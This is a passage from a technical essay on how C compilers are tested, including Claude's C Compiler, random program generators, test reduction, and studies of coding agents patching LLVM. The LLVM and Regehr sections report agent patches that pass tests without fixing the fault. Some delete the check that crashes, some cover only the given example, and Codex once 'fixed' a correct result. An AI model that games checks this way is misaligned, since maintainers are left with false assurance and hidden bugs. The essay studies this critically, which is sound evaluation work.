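| Clang, with random programs | 74.69% | 72.95% | 59.48% |

Coverage barely changed, although Csmith had found hundreds of bugs that the suites had missed. Yang and colleagues think that these coverage measures are too shallow, and that the paths the tests take through the compiler and the values they use are what matter.

A test can run the faulty line in another of their LLVM bugs without exposing the fault. If c1 is less than c2, a compiler can simplify `x == c1 || x < c2` to `x < c2`, because the second condition already covers the case in which x equals c1. LLVM checked that c1 was less than c2, but it compared them as unsigned numbers, and an unsigned comparison treats −3 as a huge positive number. With c1 = 0 and c2 = −3, the check treated 0 as less than −3, so LLVM simplified the expression to `x < -3`, which is wrong when x is 0. A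 suite that used only positive constants, such as c1 = 2 and c2 = 5, would cover every line of this code but miss the bug, because the unsigned comparison is correct for positive numbers.

Low coverage is more informative than high coverage. GCC's test suite never ran about a quarter of the compiler's lines, so it could not have found bugs in those lines.

Mutation testing measures whether the tests would detect a mistake in the compiler. A tool makes a small change to the compiler, such as replacing a signed comparison with an unsigned one, and runs the whole suite again. If any test fails, the suite has detected the change. The tool repeats this with thousands of changes and reports the share that the suite detected. In the example above, the suite with only positive constants would miss the change from signed to unsigned, even though its line coverage was perfect.

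This is slow, because each change requires a new build and a new test run. CCC took 17.5 seconds to build on Jones's machine, so building 10,000 altered versions would take about 49 hours, not counting the tests. The results also need interpretation. Some changes make no difference to what a compiler does, so no test could detect them. Others only switch off an optimisation, and tests that check a program's output won't detect those either, just as they didn't reveal that CCC's common subexpression elimination was idle.

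Researchers can use real bugs instead of artificial ones. Jones summarises *Compiler Fuzzing: How Much Does It Matter?*, in which Michaël Marcozzi and colleagues took 45 bugs that LLVM's developers had already fixed. They built 309 Debian Linux packages with and without each fix, then ran the packages' own tests. The bugs changed the compiled program in 705 combinations of bug and package, but a test failed in only two. Many of the changed programs may still have behaved correctly, but a developer who relied on those tests would have learned almost nothing about the 45 bugs.

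### Agents' changes to LLVM

Two 2026 studies had agents modify LLVM and then checked the results more closely than LLVM's own tests do. LLVM is a mature compiler with a large test suite, so the studies give an idea of how much passing a suite shows about correctness even in favourable conditions.

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?*, studied peephole optimisations, which replace a few neighbouring instructions with more efficient ones. In one of their cases, a program shifts 4 to the right by x places and keeps only the last bit. Since 4 is 100 in binary, that bit is 1 only when x is 2, so the compiler can replace both steps with the comparison x == 2.

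Xu and colleagues chose 19 improvements of this kind that people had made to LLVM since September 2025. For each one, they restored the code to its earlier state and gave an agent the original request, any available example of the code before and after, and parts of LLVM's guide for contributors. Four models attempted each task three times, for a total of 228 attempts.

Xu and colleagues first ran the tests that came with the human version of each change, which compare the text of the optimised code with a stored copy. They then automatically altered the test programs, for instance by changing a constant or an operator or by reusing an intermediate result, and obtained 18,673 variants. (Mutation testing usually alters the compiler instead.) For each variant, they used a tool called Alive2 to try to prove that the optimised code was a refinement of the original, and another tool to estimate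 its speed. An agent's patch counted as valid if it made no variant incorrect or slower.

Adding up the results for the individual tasks gives these totals, out of 57 attempts per model:

| Model | Passed the human-written tests | Valid on all variants | Also at least as fast as the human version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 39 | 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16 | 27 | 16 |
| GPT 5.4 | 11 | 36 | 13 |
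| GPT 5.4 mini | 10 | 31 | 11 |

Only 51 attempts passed the human-written tests, but 133 were valid. Much of the difference comes from tests that reject correct code. For example, a test written to match a + b fails if the compiler outputs b + a. In one task, the code added up eight copies of a one-bit number. The sum is always even, so its last bit is always 0, and some agents' versions of LLVM replaced the calculation with 0. Those versions failed because the test was written to match a longer sequence that counts bits. Xu and colleagues proposed a corresponding improvement to LLVM, and its developers accepted it.

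Not all 133 valid patches were good, though. A patch that handles only the example in the request can still be valid, because it leaves other programs unchanged and so makes them neither incorrect nor slower. Such narrow patches were the most common failure. Only 54 of the 133 matched the human version's speed on every variant.

That total is close to the 51 that passed the human-written tests, but the two groups overlap only partly. The counts for each task imply that at least 15 of the 54 best patches failed those tests, and at least 12 of the 51 passing patches did worse than the human version on at least one variant. At least 6 of the passing patches weren't valid.

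Patches that make LLVM produce wrong code are the most serious. GPT 5.4 mini wrote at least one such patch for 7 of the 19 tasks, GPT 5.4 for 5 and Gemini 3 Flash for 4. Xu and colleagues found none from Sonnet 4.6 and none among the human versions. Almost all the failures in the human versions were cases of slower code.

In the other study, *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested repairs. They collected 229 bugs in LLVM's optimiser (160 crashes and 69 miscompilations). Each bug came with at least one program that triggered it and an average of about 740 regression tests for the affected part of LLVM. Five models, four of them from late 2025, each tried to fix the bugs once in a general-purpose agent and once in llvm-autofix-mini, which Zheng and colleagues had built for LLVM.

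The best combination of model and agent, GPT 5 with llvm-autofix-mini, produced patches that passed all the tests for 118 of the 229 bugs. An experienced LLVM developer then read every passing patch and judged only 46 of GPT 5's 118 to be sound and worth submitting for review. Across all ten combinations, the percentages that Zheng and colleagues report work out to 184 valid patches out of 518 that passed, or 36%.

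Some of the rejected patches altered the check that made the compiler crash but left the underlying fault in place. Others changed the wrong part of the code, worked only for the programs in the tests, or avoided the bug by disabling an optimisation in more cases than necessary. Disabling an optimisation too often can leave the compiler correct but make the programs it compiles slower, so the 64% of patches that the reviewer rejected did not all cause miscompilation.

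A single reviewer made the judgments, and another might have judged some patches differently. But LLVM's own rules also allow one reviewer to approve a change, so the standard was realistic. LLVM's developers found it hard to meet too, as reviewers accepted fewer than half of their initial fixes for the bugs in the full collection without further corrections. Newer models may well produce better patches, but that wouldn't make the tests any stricter. As Zheng and colleagues explain, LLVM's tests usually capture particular symptoms and don't specify everything the compiler should do.

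GPT 5's passing patches from llvm-autofix-mini were valid more often for miscompilations (17 of 27, or 63%) than for crashes (29 of 91, or 32%). The way the harness checked the patches may explain the difference. A patch for a crash mainly has to stop the compiler from crashing on the triggering program, and removing the internal check that failed is enough to do that. For a miscompilation, the harness used Alive2 to compare the optimised code with the original, so the patch had to make the translation of that program correct.

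## What does compiling Linux and other large programs show?

Conformance tests are short, and each one uses only a few language features. The Linux kernel has thousands of source files that must work together, and its developers didn't write them with a new compiler in mind, so compiling it was a natural goal for CCC. "CCC compiles Linux" can mean that CCC accepts every file, that the object files link, that the kernel boots, or that the kernel passes its own tests.

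### From accepting the files to passing the tests

A compiler that accepts every file can parse the code and doesn't crash on it. But a compiler that writes empty object files could also accept every file, just as it could pass GCC's compile-only tests. Acceptance is even weaker evidence for CCC, which does no type checking and so has fewer reasons to reject a file.

If the program links, the compiler has also produced the functions and variables that other files refer to, under the right names. Empty object files would fail to link. But the linker doesn't check what the instructions do. The function that Ubuntu's compiler miscompiled, so that 1 compared as greater than 255, would still link.

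Booting is the first sign that the compiled instructions work. It is a demanding test because a mistake in the code that manages memory or switches between programs will often stop the whole machine. Nick Desaulniers, who spent nearly a decade at Google getting Clang to build Linux, wrote on Hacker News that booting was a separate milestone from building. He put the correctness of the generated code after both, and added that "the jury is still out" on correctness even for production compilers.

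Booting Linux leaves much of the kernel unused. A virtual machine that boots to a command prompt never runs the drivers for hardware it lacks or the file systems it doesn't mount, and it skips most of the code that handles disk failures and memory shortages. The functions that do run receive only the values that occur during startup, and many miscompilations show up only with unusual values. CCC could already build a bootable kernel when the compiler researcher John Regehr used randomly generated programs to find and fix 11 more bugs in it.

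A program's own tests run more of its code and compare the results with known answers. But developers write these tests to catch mistakes in the source code, and they can be poor at catching a compiler's mistakes, as Marcozzi and colleagues found with the Debian packages.

Carlini claims different things for different programs: PostgreSQL compiles, Linux boots and Doom runs.

### A kernel written for GCC

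Compiling Linux tests a compiler's support for GCC's extensions to C as much as its support for C itself. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Programming Language* page, developers typically compile the kernel with GCC in a mode that adds GNU extensions to the 2011 C standard, and the kernel uses many of them "as a matter of course". A compiler can ignore some of these extensions and still produce working code. For example, certain attributes, which are notes attached to a function or variable, only help the compiler produce faster code or better warnings.

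Other extensions are essential. Inline assembly lets a programmer put machine instructions inside a C function, and `asm goto` lets those instructions jump to a label in the surrounding C code. In the same Hacker News discussion, Desaulniers recalled that Clang had only just become able to build the x86-64 kernel when the kernel's maintainers made `asm goto` compulsory. They were rushing out fixes for the processor flaws Meltdown and Spectre and didn't want to support compilers without it. Clang could no longer build the kernel, although its handling of standard C had not changed.

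CCC builds Linux but breaks the C standard by accepting arithmetic on structs. A compiler that follows the standard perfectly can still fail to build Linux.

The kernel also has almost no floating-point arithmetic and doesn't link to the standard C library, so other tests have to cover these. *Evaluating Claude’s C Compiler Against GCC* tested floating-point arithmetic on a small scale with a program that used infinities, negative zero and accumulated rounding errors. The program's output was the same under both compilers.

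The kernel version also matters, because a claim that is true of one version of Linux may not hold for the next. A commenter called MaskRay first tried CCC on a newer kernel than Linux 6.9, the version Carlini had named. CCC reported syntax errors in lines that used `__typeof_unqual__`, another extension.

### Why one kernel booted and another didn't link

Three days after Carlini announced CCC, harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC* (2026) reported an independent attempt to build Linux 6.9 for x86-64. The test used the kernel's default configuration on two identical virtual machines. GCC produced a kernel in 73 minutes. CCC compiled all 2,844 C files with 96 warnings and no errors, but linking failed with about 40,784 undefined references, so the build produced no kernel.

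Carlini's kernel did boot, and the two results are compatible because the builds used different tools. CCC has its own assembler and linker, but users can choose GCC's instead. The package listing in AUR (2026), a collection of build recipes for Arch Linux, includes the options `gcc_assembler`, `gcc_linker` and `gcc_m16`. The `gcc_m16` option uses GCC for the 16-bit startup code, and harshanu.space turned on only that one. MaskRay's attempt at Linux 6.9 for x86-64 used CCC's assembler even more widely than harshanu.space did.

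| | Carlini's demonstration | harshanu.space | MaskRay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembler for the compiled C files | GCC's | CCC's | Probably CCC's |
| Assembler for the kernel's own assembly files | GCC's | GCC's | CCC's |
| Linker | GCC's | Not stated, probably GNU's | GNU's |
| Result | Boots | Fails to link | Assembler errors |

The assembler and linker that Carlini calls GCC's are GNU tools from a separate package, binutils. The entry "probably GNU's" is an inference. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Building Linux with Clang/LLVM*, a kernel build selects the compiler and the linker separately, and GNU tools are the traditional choice. Replacing the compiler with CCC would therefore have left the GNU linker in place.

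If so, the linker was working properly, and the fault was in the object files it received. Some of the errors involved the kernel's table of exported symbols, which loadable modules use to find kernel functions. The others involved the jump table, which saves Linux from repeatedly checking whether features that are usually off, such as tracing, are on. Where each check would be, the kernel has an instruction that does nothing, and the table records its address so that the kernel can later overwrite it with a jump. The C source creates the table entries with `asm goto`, and the assembler has to turn them into references that the linker can fill in.

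CCC got these references wrong. The most likely cause is its assembler, since Carlini's build used GCC's assembler and worked. The error count is a poor guide to the number of bugs, because one mistake in handling jump-table entries would recur wherever the kernel uses one. *Evaluating Claude’s C Compiler Against GCC* tested ordinary linking with a small program split into two files that shared a counter, and CCC linked them correctly.

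MaskRay's build errors came from instructions that CCC's assembler didn't support, some of them in startup code. Smaller kernel configurations gave fewer errors, and the RISC-V version of Linux 6.9 built successfully.

### SQLite gives the right answers, very slowly

harshanu.space also compiled SQLite, whose developers distribute it as one large C file. The test ran 42 database operations on a table of 100,000 rows and another of 10,000. CCC's version gave the same query results as GCC's. It also passed five extra tests, which covered missing values, a one-megabyte item, a recursive query, Unicode text and integer overflow. These were the tester's own checks, not SQLite's test suite.

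With GCC's optimisation off (`-O0`), the benchmark took 10.3 seconds. With CCC it took 2 hours and 6 minutes, or 737 times as long. A single query accounts for about 98% of that time:

| Operation | GCC at -O0 | CCC | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows whose value is NOT IN the second table | 0.047 s | 7,432 s | 158,129 |
| Join of the two tables, with grouping | 0.002 s | 52.5 s | 26,235 |
| Rows whose value is IN the second table | 0.020 s | 15.5 s | 777 |
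| Insert 100,000 rows | 0.065 s | 0.113 s | 1.7 |
| Delete a table | 0.051 s | 0.057 s | 1.1 |

The author blames the slowdown on how CCC uses registers, the processor's small set of fast storage locations. CCC keeps most variables in memory and copies them to and from registers. In a small test with 32 variables, this made CCC's code 4.2 times slower than GCC's at `-O0`. The author adds a further factor of two or three because CCC's larger program fits less well in the processor's cache. The author says these effects compound over a billion steps, one for each pair of rows, to make the program 158,000 times slower.

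They don't compound in that way. If every step takes 12 times as long, a billion steps also take 12 times as long. The query would have finished in about 0.6 seconds.

The GCC figure of 0.047 seconds is also impossible if both programs took a billion steps. It would require 21 billion steps a second, or more than four per clock cycle on a 5 GHz processor, and each step needs many instructions.

Other measurements suggest that CCC's usual slowdown is modest. Chips and Cheese's *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler*, a satirical article with real benchmarks, found that eight standard C programs lost somewhat more than 70% of their performance on average, so they typically took more than three times as long. Gnanasekaran's *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler* tested a program that simulates a Turing machine and found that CCC's code was 2.76 times slower than GCC's optimised code and 12% faster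 than its unoptimised code.

A much larger ratio usually means that one program is doing more work. The developer of LCCC, a modified version of CCC, timed six small programs compiled with CCC and with GCC at `-O2`. Five of them took between 1.1 and about 7 times as long when compiled with CCC. The sixth, which adds up numbers with a function that calls itself 10 million times, took 136 times as long, probably because GCC had replaced the calls with a loop. But GCC at `-O0` does almost no optimisation, so this can't explain the SQLite slowdown.

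The two copies of SQLite therefore probably ran different algorithms, although nobody seems to have confirmed this. SQLite's *IN-Operator Implementation Notes* describe a slow scan of the whole list and a faster binary search, which SQLite uses. Both give the same answer. A binary search of 10,000 values takes about 14 comparisons, so 100,000 searches take 1.4 million, which is feasible in 0.047 seconds. Scanning the list each time would take up to a billion comparisons, about 700 times as many. Multiplied by the author's factor of 12, that gives a slowdown of roughly 8,600, still too small to explain the measured slowdown.

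Rebuilding the list for every row would fit the measured ratio better. GCC's version would insert 10,000 values once and then do 100,000 searches, for a total of 110,000 operations. CCC's would do about a billion insertions, some 9,000 times as many operations, and each would only have to be about 17 times slower to produce that ratio. SQLite's own source code has had a similar bug, in a version that reran a subquery inside a loop, so that the running time grew with the square of the table's size (SQLite, 2016).

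A single badly compiled condition, such as a check of whether the list already exists, could cause this. If the check always fails, SQLite rebuilds the list and gets the same answer. The output is right, and the definition of correctness leaves out running time, so CCC has not violated it on this input. But in another program, the same mistake could affect a check of whether a payment has already gone through, and then the output would be wrong.

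There are more innocent explanations. For example, C source can select different code for different compilers, so the two builds may not have used quite the same source. A good first check is SQLite's `EXPLAIN QUERY PLAN` command, which lists the steps SQLite will use to run a query. If the two copies print different plans, the next step is to find the condition that made them choose differently. If the plans are the same, the difference must arise while SQLite carries them out.

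The SQLite test also showed that CCC produced identical programs, byte for byte, at `-O0` and `-O2`. The author found that CCC ignores the optimisation setting and always runs the same 15 passes. This affects how to read its score on GCC's torture tests, because runs that differ only in that setting test the same machine code again, whereas with GCC each would be a new test of the optimiser.

### Finding the file that breaks the kernel

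When a kernel doesn't boot, it is hard to tell which of its thousands of files the compiler got wrong. Carlini therefore used GCC as an oracle. A script compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with CCC. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in the files CCC had compiled. If it didn't, the script recompiled some of those files with GCC to narrow down the fault.

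Suppose CCC miscompiles exactly one of 2,844 files, and that file always stops the kernel from booting. The first build compiles half the files with CCC. If that kernel doesn't boot, the bad file is among those 1,422; otherwise it is in the other half. Each further build halves the number of files left to check, to 711, then 356, and so on. Because 2,844 is between 2¹¹ (2,048) and 2¹² (4,096), 12 builds are enough to find the file.

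That would take about 15 hours on the machine in the harshanu.space test, where a full build took 73 minutes. But the tester can compile every file once with each compiler, keep both object files and choose which to link for each trial, so that each trial needs only a link and a boot.

Random selection also lets several agents work at once. If CCC miscompiles 20 files and compiles the whole kernel, every agent sees the boot stop at the same first failure. If each agent instead has CCC compile a random 5% of the files, about 142, its sample has a 38% chance of including exactly one of those 20 files and a 36% chance of including none. Different agents will usually find different miscompiled files.

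When two compilers build different files of the same kernel, both must place each field of the shared data structures at the same position in memory. If CCC used a wrong but consistent layout, a kernel compiled entirely with CCC might still boot, but a mixed one would fail. The script checks only whether the kernel boots, so this method can't find a miscompilation in code that the boot doesn't use.

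Even after CCC could handle every file in these mixed builds, Carlini found pairs of files that worked when CCC compiled only one of them but failed when it compiled both. Carlini doesn't say why, but a shortage of stack space could cause such failures. Functions keep their local variables on the stack, and the Linux kernel on x86-64 normally gives each task only 16 kilobytes of stack for running kernel code. In the harshanu.space test, CCC used about 11 kilobytes for one function with 32 variables. If a function that large called another of similar size in a different file, the two would overflow the stack. Compiling either file with GCC would reduce that function's stack use enough for both to fit.

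Binary search doesn't work on such a pair. About half the time, the first split puts the two files in different halves. The build with only the first half compiled by CCC then works, so the search moves to the second half. Every build there works too, and the search ends at a file that may have nothing wrong with it. Trying every pair would take up to 4,042,746 builds.

Delta debugging is a family of methods for finding a small set of changes that together cause a failure. One version finds the pair by first testing each half of the files separately. If each half works alone but the whole fails, the failure must involve a file from each. The method then keeps compiling the second half with CCC while it searches the first, which takes 11 builds. Once it finds the file there, it keeps compiling that file with CCC and searches the second half, which takes another 11. With the two initial tests,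 the total is 24 builds, only twice as many as for a single bad file.

### Compiling a compiler with itself

Developers of a C compiler written in C can use the compiler itself as a large test program. An existing compiler compiles the new compiler's source to produce stage 1. Stage 1 then compiles the same source to produce stage 2, and stage 2 compiles it again to produce stage 3.

Stages 1 and 2 may contain different instructions, because different compilers produced them. But they come from the same source, so they should translate any file the same way. Stages 2 and 3 are their respective translations of the compiler's own source, so they should be identical. If they differ, and the compiler doesn't insert things like the current time into its output, something has probably gone wrong in the translation.

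The test runs a great deal of code, and nobody has to work out the expected output by hand. It still misses bugs in features that the compiler's own source doesn't use. If the source never compares a signed byte with an unsigned one, the compiler could get that comparison wrong and stages 2 and 3 would still match.

CCC can't be tested this way because it is written in Rust and compiles only C. A Rust compiler has to build it, so its source never passes through its own parser or optimiser. The same is true of jcc.

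The nearest substitute is to use CCC to build another compiler written in C and check whether it behaves like a copy built with GCC. Chips and Cheese ran a benchmark that comes close to this, 502.gcc, which is an old version of GCC. The copy built with CCC crashed on every attempt on an Arm processor and completed only some of its runs on x86-64. Undefined behaviour in the old source could be responsible, but a miscompilation is at least as likely.

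## What can randomly generated programs reveal, and what does a clean run prove?

A failure in a real program can be hard to interpret. When the copy of GCC that CCC had built crashed, the cause could have been a miscompilation or undefined behaviour in the old source. A random program generator avoids this ambiguity by producing programs that have no undefined behaviour and only one permitted result. It can also produce many of them overnight, with combinations of language features that programmers rarely use.

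### How Csmith writes a program

Csmith, the generator that Yang and colleagues built, first creates some random struct types. It then writes the program from the top down, beginning with one function that `main` will call. At each point, it picks from a table of what C allows there, such as an assignment, an `if` or a loop, according to set probabilities. A filter rejects choices that make no sense there, such as a `continue` outside a loop. If the new statement needs a variable or a function, Csmith picks an existing one or creates another. It fills in the parts of the statement the same way, down to single variables and constants.

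The finished program prints a checksum of the final values of its non-pointer global variables. If a miscompilation changes one of those values, the checksum almost always changes too.

Avoiding undefined behaviour is the hard part of generating random programs. Csmith rules out some kinds easily by giving every variable an initial value and never writing a function that calls itself. For other kinds, it has to analyse the program while writing it, tracking where each pointer may point and which variables each piece of code may read or change. Suppose it has written `p +` and randomly picks a call to `f()` as the right operand. If `f` may change `p`, the sum could depend on which operand the compiler evaluates first, so Csmith discards the call and picks again.

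If the last line of a loop sets a pointer to null, a write through that pointer in the first line is fine on the first pass but undefined on the second. Csmith therefore analyses each loop again once it is complete, and deletes statements from the end until the whole loop is safe.

For arithmetic, Csmith puts the check into the program itself. It replaces a division, for example, with a call to a function like this one:

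```c
int safe_div(int x, int y) {
    if (y == 0 || (x == INT_MIN && y == -1)) return x;
    return x / y;
}
```

The second condition prevents the overflow caused by dividing the most negative integer by −1. These wrappers make every calculation safe but surround it with conditions, so a plain `(x * 4) / 4` rarely appears in a Csmith program. Csmith is therefore poor at testing the optimisation that simplifies it.

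### How YARPGen predicts the output

YARPGen, a later generator, doesn't use the wrappers. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr explain in *Random Testing for C and C++ Compilers with YARPGen* (2020) that its first version normally generates programs without loops and calculates the value of every variable as it goes. It can therefore detect which operations would be undefined and change only those. If a is 2,147,483,647 and b is 1, a + b would overflow, so YARPGen generates a − b instead. It replaces a division by zero with a multiplication. Livinskii and colleagues tested these replacements on all 4-bit numbers and proved some of them correct for 32 and 64 bits.

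YARPGen puts the initial values in a separate file from the functions under test, because a compiler with access to all the values might compute the answer in advance and delete the calculations.

YARPGen can compute the correct output of each program it generates, so it could store that output in the program as a self-check. Livinskii and colleagues usually compare the outputs of different compilers instead, because they need to cut a failing test down to a few lines, and nearly every cut would change the correct output and make the stored one wrong.

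Programs drawn from one fixed set of probabilities tend to look alike, so YARPGen draws new probabilities for each program. In one program, 85% of the variables might be of type `char`, and in the next only 3%. YARPGen is also designed to repeat some constants and subexpressions. Common subexpression elimination, for example, applies only when an expression occurs more than once, and independent random choices would seldom repeat one.

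### Comparing the compilers

With two compilers, different checksums show that at least one compiler is wrong. With three or more, the tester can take a majority vote. If the GCC and Clang builds print the same checksum and the CCC build prints a different one, CCC is probably at fault.

The vote fails if most of the compilers make the same mistake. Yang and colleagues had never seen this happen, or even seen two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong checksum. They think this is because most bugs are in code that works on a compiler's intermediate language, which differs greatly between compilers. An agent-written compiler may be less independent, since the model was probably trained on the source of GCC and Clang, but nobody seems to have found a case where this caused a vote to fail.

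About 10% of Csmith's programs appear to run forever. Testers stop them after a few seconds and usually learn nothing from them.

Yang and colleagues tested compilers with Csmith for three years and by 2011 had reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. GCC's developers considered 25 of the GCC bugs serious enough to delay a release. All 11 compilers they tested crashed on some valid programs and miscompiled others, although in CompCert the wrong code came from parts its proof didn't cover. Over two years, YARPGen later found 83 more bugs in GCC, 62 in LLVM and 76 in Intel's C++ compiler.

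Developers of ordinary software such as SQLite, Chromium and LibreOffice independently ran into about 10% of the LLVM bugs that YARPGen found.

### Turning one program into many

Testers can also start with an existing program and change it in ways that shouldn't affect its output. Le, Afshari and Su, in *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs*, run a program P on a set of inputs I and record which statements never run. They then delete some of those statements at random. The new program, Q, may behave differently on other inputs, but on the recorded ones it must do the same:

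∀i ∈ I, P(i) = Q(i)

If the compiled versions of P and Q disagree on one of these inputs, the compiler has mistranslated at least one of them. This test needs only one compiler. The deleted statements don't run on these inputs, but they can still affect how the compiler translates the rest of the program, because the translation has to be correct for every input, including those the tester doesn't use.

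One of the bugs came from a GCC test that had passed on every compiler. In the test, a function receives three small structs and checks their fields. Each check calls `abort` if the value is wrong, but the values are right, so no `abort` ever runs. Le and colleagues deleted some of the `abort` calls. This made the function short enough for Clang to inline (copy into its caller), which exposed a conflict between two other optimisations. One replaced the reads of a three-byte struct with a single four-byte read. The other treated this read as undefined behaviour because it went past the end of the struct, and left out the instructions that set the fields.

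Le and colleagues found 147 bugs in GCC and LLVM in eleven months. *Finding Compiler Bugs via Live Code Mutation*, by Sun, Le and Su, extended the method from unexecuted code to code that runs. In the LLVM forum thread *Testing compiler reliability using Csmith*, the group reported a total of 1,602 bugs in the two compilers by December 2018, of which developers had fixed 1,007.

Skeletal program enumeration keeps the structure of a program and changes which variable appears where. Zhang, Sun and Su (2016), in *Skeletal Program Enumeration for Rigorous Compiler Testing*, give this example in a simple teaching language:

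```
a := 10
b := 1
while (a) do a := a - b
```

The program uses a variable in six places, and each can be a or b, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible versions. Swapping a and b throughout a program changes only the names, so the 64 versions form 32 pairs, and the tester needs only one from each pair. The saving grows quickly with more variables. For GCC's test suite, Zhang and colleagues estimate that testing every version would take more than 40,000 years, while leaving out renamed copies reduces this to less than a month.

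Unlike random testing, this method is exhaustive within its limits. If a compiler handles every version of a skeleton correctly, no other arrangement of the same variables in that skeleton can cause a failure. The tester has to discard versions with undefined behaviour, such as those that read a variable before setting it.

In under six months, the method led to 217 confirmed bug reports for GCC and Clang. One test from GCC's suite stored 1 in a variable `a`, then stored 2 in it under a second name, `b`, and returned `b`. One of the enumerated versions returned `a` instead. The result should still have been 2, but GCC's optimiser didn't detect that the two names referred to the same memory, so the program returned 1. GCC had contained this bug for over ten years.

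### Shrinking a failure

Csmith finds the most compiler crashes when its programs are large, averaging 81 kilobytes. Programs that size are tedious to search for the code that triggers a bug, and compiler developers ignore reports that contain them, so testers shrink them with a test-case reducer such as C-Reduce.

The tester writes a script that checks whether a program still shows the problem. For CCC, the script could check that GCC and Clang agree and that CCC's result differs. The reducer deletes part of the failing program, such as a function, a statement or half an expression, and runs the script. It keeps the smaller program if the problem remains, and otherwise restores the deleted part and tries another change. It stops when none of its changes can shrink the program further without losing the problem, which typically leaves a few lines.

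The reducer may introduce undefined behaviour. Suppose the program contains `int d = 5;` and later prints `x / d`. The reducer may shorten the first statement to `int d;`, which leaves `d` without a defined value. GCC and Clang might happen to print the same number while CCC prints a different one, and the script would accept the program. All three compilers would be correct, and the original bug might have disappeared from the test. Livinskii and colleagues guard against this by also running tools that detect undefined behaviour during the reduction.

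### Regehr's test of CCC

John Regehr, whose research group at the University of Utah produced both Csmith and YARPGen, became interested in CCC because of an earlier report posted on GitHub. The report listed 14 miscompilations among 101 Csmith programs and 5 among 101 YARPGen programs.

These are high rates. Yang and colleagues ran a million Csmith programs through 21 older releases of GCC and LLVM. No GCC release miscompiled more than about 0.04% of them. LLVM's worst release miscompiled 7.5%, and the newest LLVM release tested, 2.8, miscompiled 0.0002%. The comparison is rough because Csmith has changed since then and the failure rate depends on how testers configure the generator.

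In March 2026, Regehr (2026) ran the first version of YARPGen against CCC in a loop and used C-Vise, a relative of C-Reduce, to shrink each program that CCC miscompiled. Regehr gave each reduced program to OpenAI's Codex and asked it to fix the bug and add a regression test. Codex could also compare CCC with GCC and LLVM, but it received no other guidance. After 11 fixes, YARPGen ran overnight and generated about 200,000 programs without finding another miscompilation. Regehr then switched to Csmith, which also found none in an overnight run of about 200,000 programs.

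After reduction, one of the programs that CCC miscompiled was equivalent to this:

```c
#include <stdio.h>

unsigned int a = 3357492005;
int b;
unsigned long long seed;

void hash(long long *s, int value) { *s = *s ^ value; }

int main(void) {
    b = a / 3L;
    hash((long long *)&seed, b);
    printf("%llu\n", seed);
    return 0;
}
```

The L makes 3 a `long`, which has 64 bits on an ordinary 64-bit Linux machine, so C converts `a` to 64 bits before dividing, without changing its value. Dividing 3,357,492,005 by 3 and dropping the remainder gives 1,119,164,001, which fits in the `int` variable `b`. The function `hash` then combines this value with `seed` by exclusive or, which leaves it unchanged because `seed` starts at 0. The program should therefore print 1119164001.

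Regehr doesn't say what CCC's version printed. One way to go wrong would be to read `a` as a signed 32-bit number. Its value would then be

3,357,492,005 − 4,294,967,296 = −937,475,291

and a third of that is −312,491,763. `hash` would widen this negative number to 64 bits, and because the program prints `seed` as unsigned, the output would be 18446744073397059853.

The mistake may have been a subtler one in how CCC optimised division by constants. One of the 11 bugs was in that optimisation, where CCC wrongly assumed that large unsigned numbers fit in a signed 32-bit integer. A common way to divide a signed 32-bit integer by 3 is to multiply it by 1,431,655,766 and drop the lowest 32 bits of the product. This works for positive numbers up to 2,147,483,647. For the larger number in `a`, it gives 1,119,164,002, which is too high by one.

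Judging by the summaries that Codex wrote, 10 of the 11 bugs involved the size or sign of an integer. For example, CCC could ignore a conversion when checking whether a condition was always true. On ordinary compilers, converting 256 to a signed one-byte number gives 0, so the body of `if ((signed char)256)` should never run. If the compiler ignores the conversion, the condition is 256, which counts as true, and the body runs. In the other bug, CCC merged a comparison with a later jump even when the code between them had loaded a different value, so the jump could depend on the wrong value.

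Regehr calls these surface-level bugs, the kind someone would introduce by writing a C compiler without reading the standard closely. He can't recall the group finding any like them in GCC. In mature compilers, random testing mostly finds mistakes in the optimiser. But according to Codex, seven of CCC's 11 bugs were also in optimisation passes, and four of those came from replacing a 64-bit operation with a narrower one. CCC ignores the optimisation setting, so users couldn't have avoided these bugs by turning optimisation off.

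Codex went badly wrong once, when a poorly reduced test contained undefined behaviour. CCC's result for that program was allowed, but Codex tried to fix the compiler anyway. Regehr noticed and discarded the work. An agent running unattended might have kept the change and added a regression test to protect it.

Otherwise the repairs seem to have been general. If Codex had patched only the patterns in the reduced tests, the later programs would probably have exposed some of the bugs again. Human developers sometimes fix only the example in a bug report, and YARPGen found five bugs in LLVM and six in GCC that developers had already partly fixed this way. But Regehr never studied Codex's fixes, so he can't say whether they are good beyond passing the tests. Codex may also have drawn on the many C compilers in its training data.

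The Csmith run is the stronger evidence because only YARPGen programs had guided the repairs, so Csmith's programs were effectively held-out tests. At the failure rate in the GitHub report, about 28,000 of the 200,000 would have failed.

### What 200,000 clean tests establish

A sample of 101 programs gives only a rough idea of the true failure rate. One standard method, the Wilson interval, keeps every rate p for which the observed share p̂ lies within 1.96 standard errors:

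|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

With n = 101, this gives the following 95% intervals:

| Generator | Miscompiled | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Csmith | 14 of 101 | 13.9% | 8.4% to 21.9% |
| YARPGen | 5 of 101 | 5.0% | 2.1% to 11.1% |

The same method gives 4% to 18% for jcc's first run, in which 6 of 67 usable Csmith programs produced wrong results. These samples are too small to tell whether CCC or jcc was the better compiler before repair.

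A clean run doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero, but it does set an upper limit. If the compiler miscompiles a share p of the generated programs, the chance that n programs in a row all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 200,000 clean tests, it gives 3/200,000, or 1.5 miscompilations per 100,000 generated programs. Even if CCC's original failure rate on Csmith programs was only 8.4%, the bottom of its interval, the repairs cut that rate by a factor of more than 5,000.

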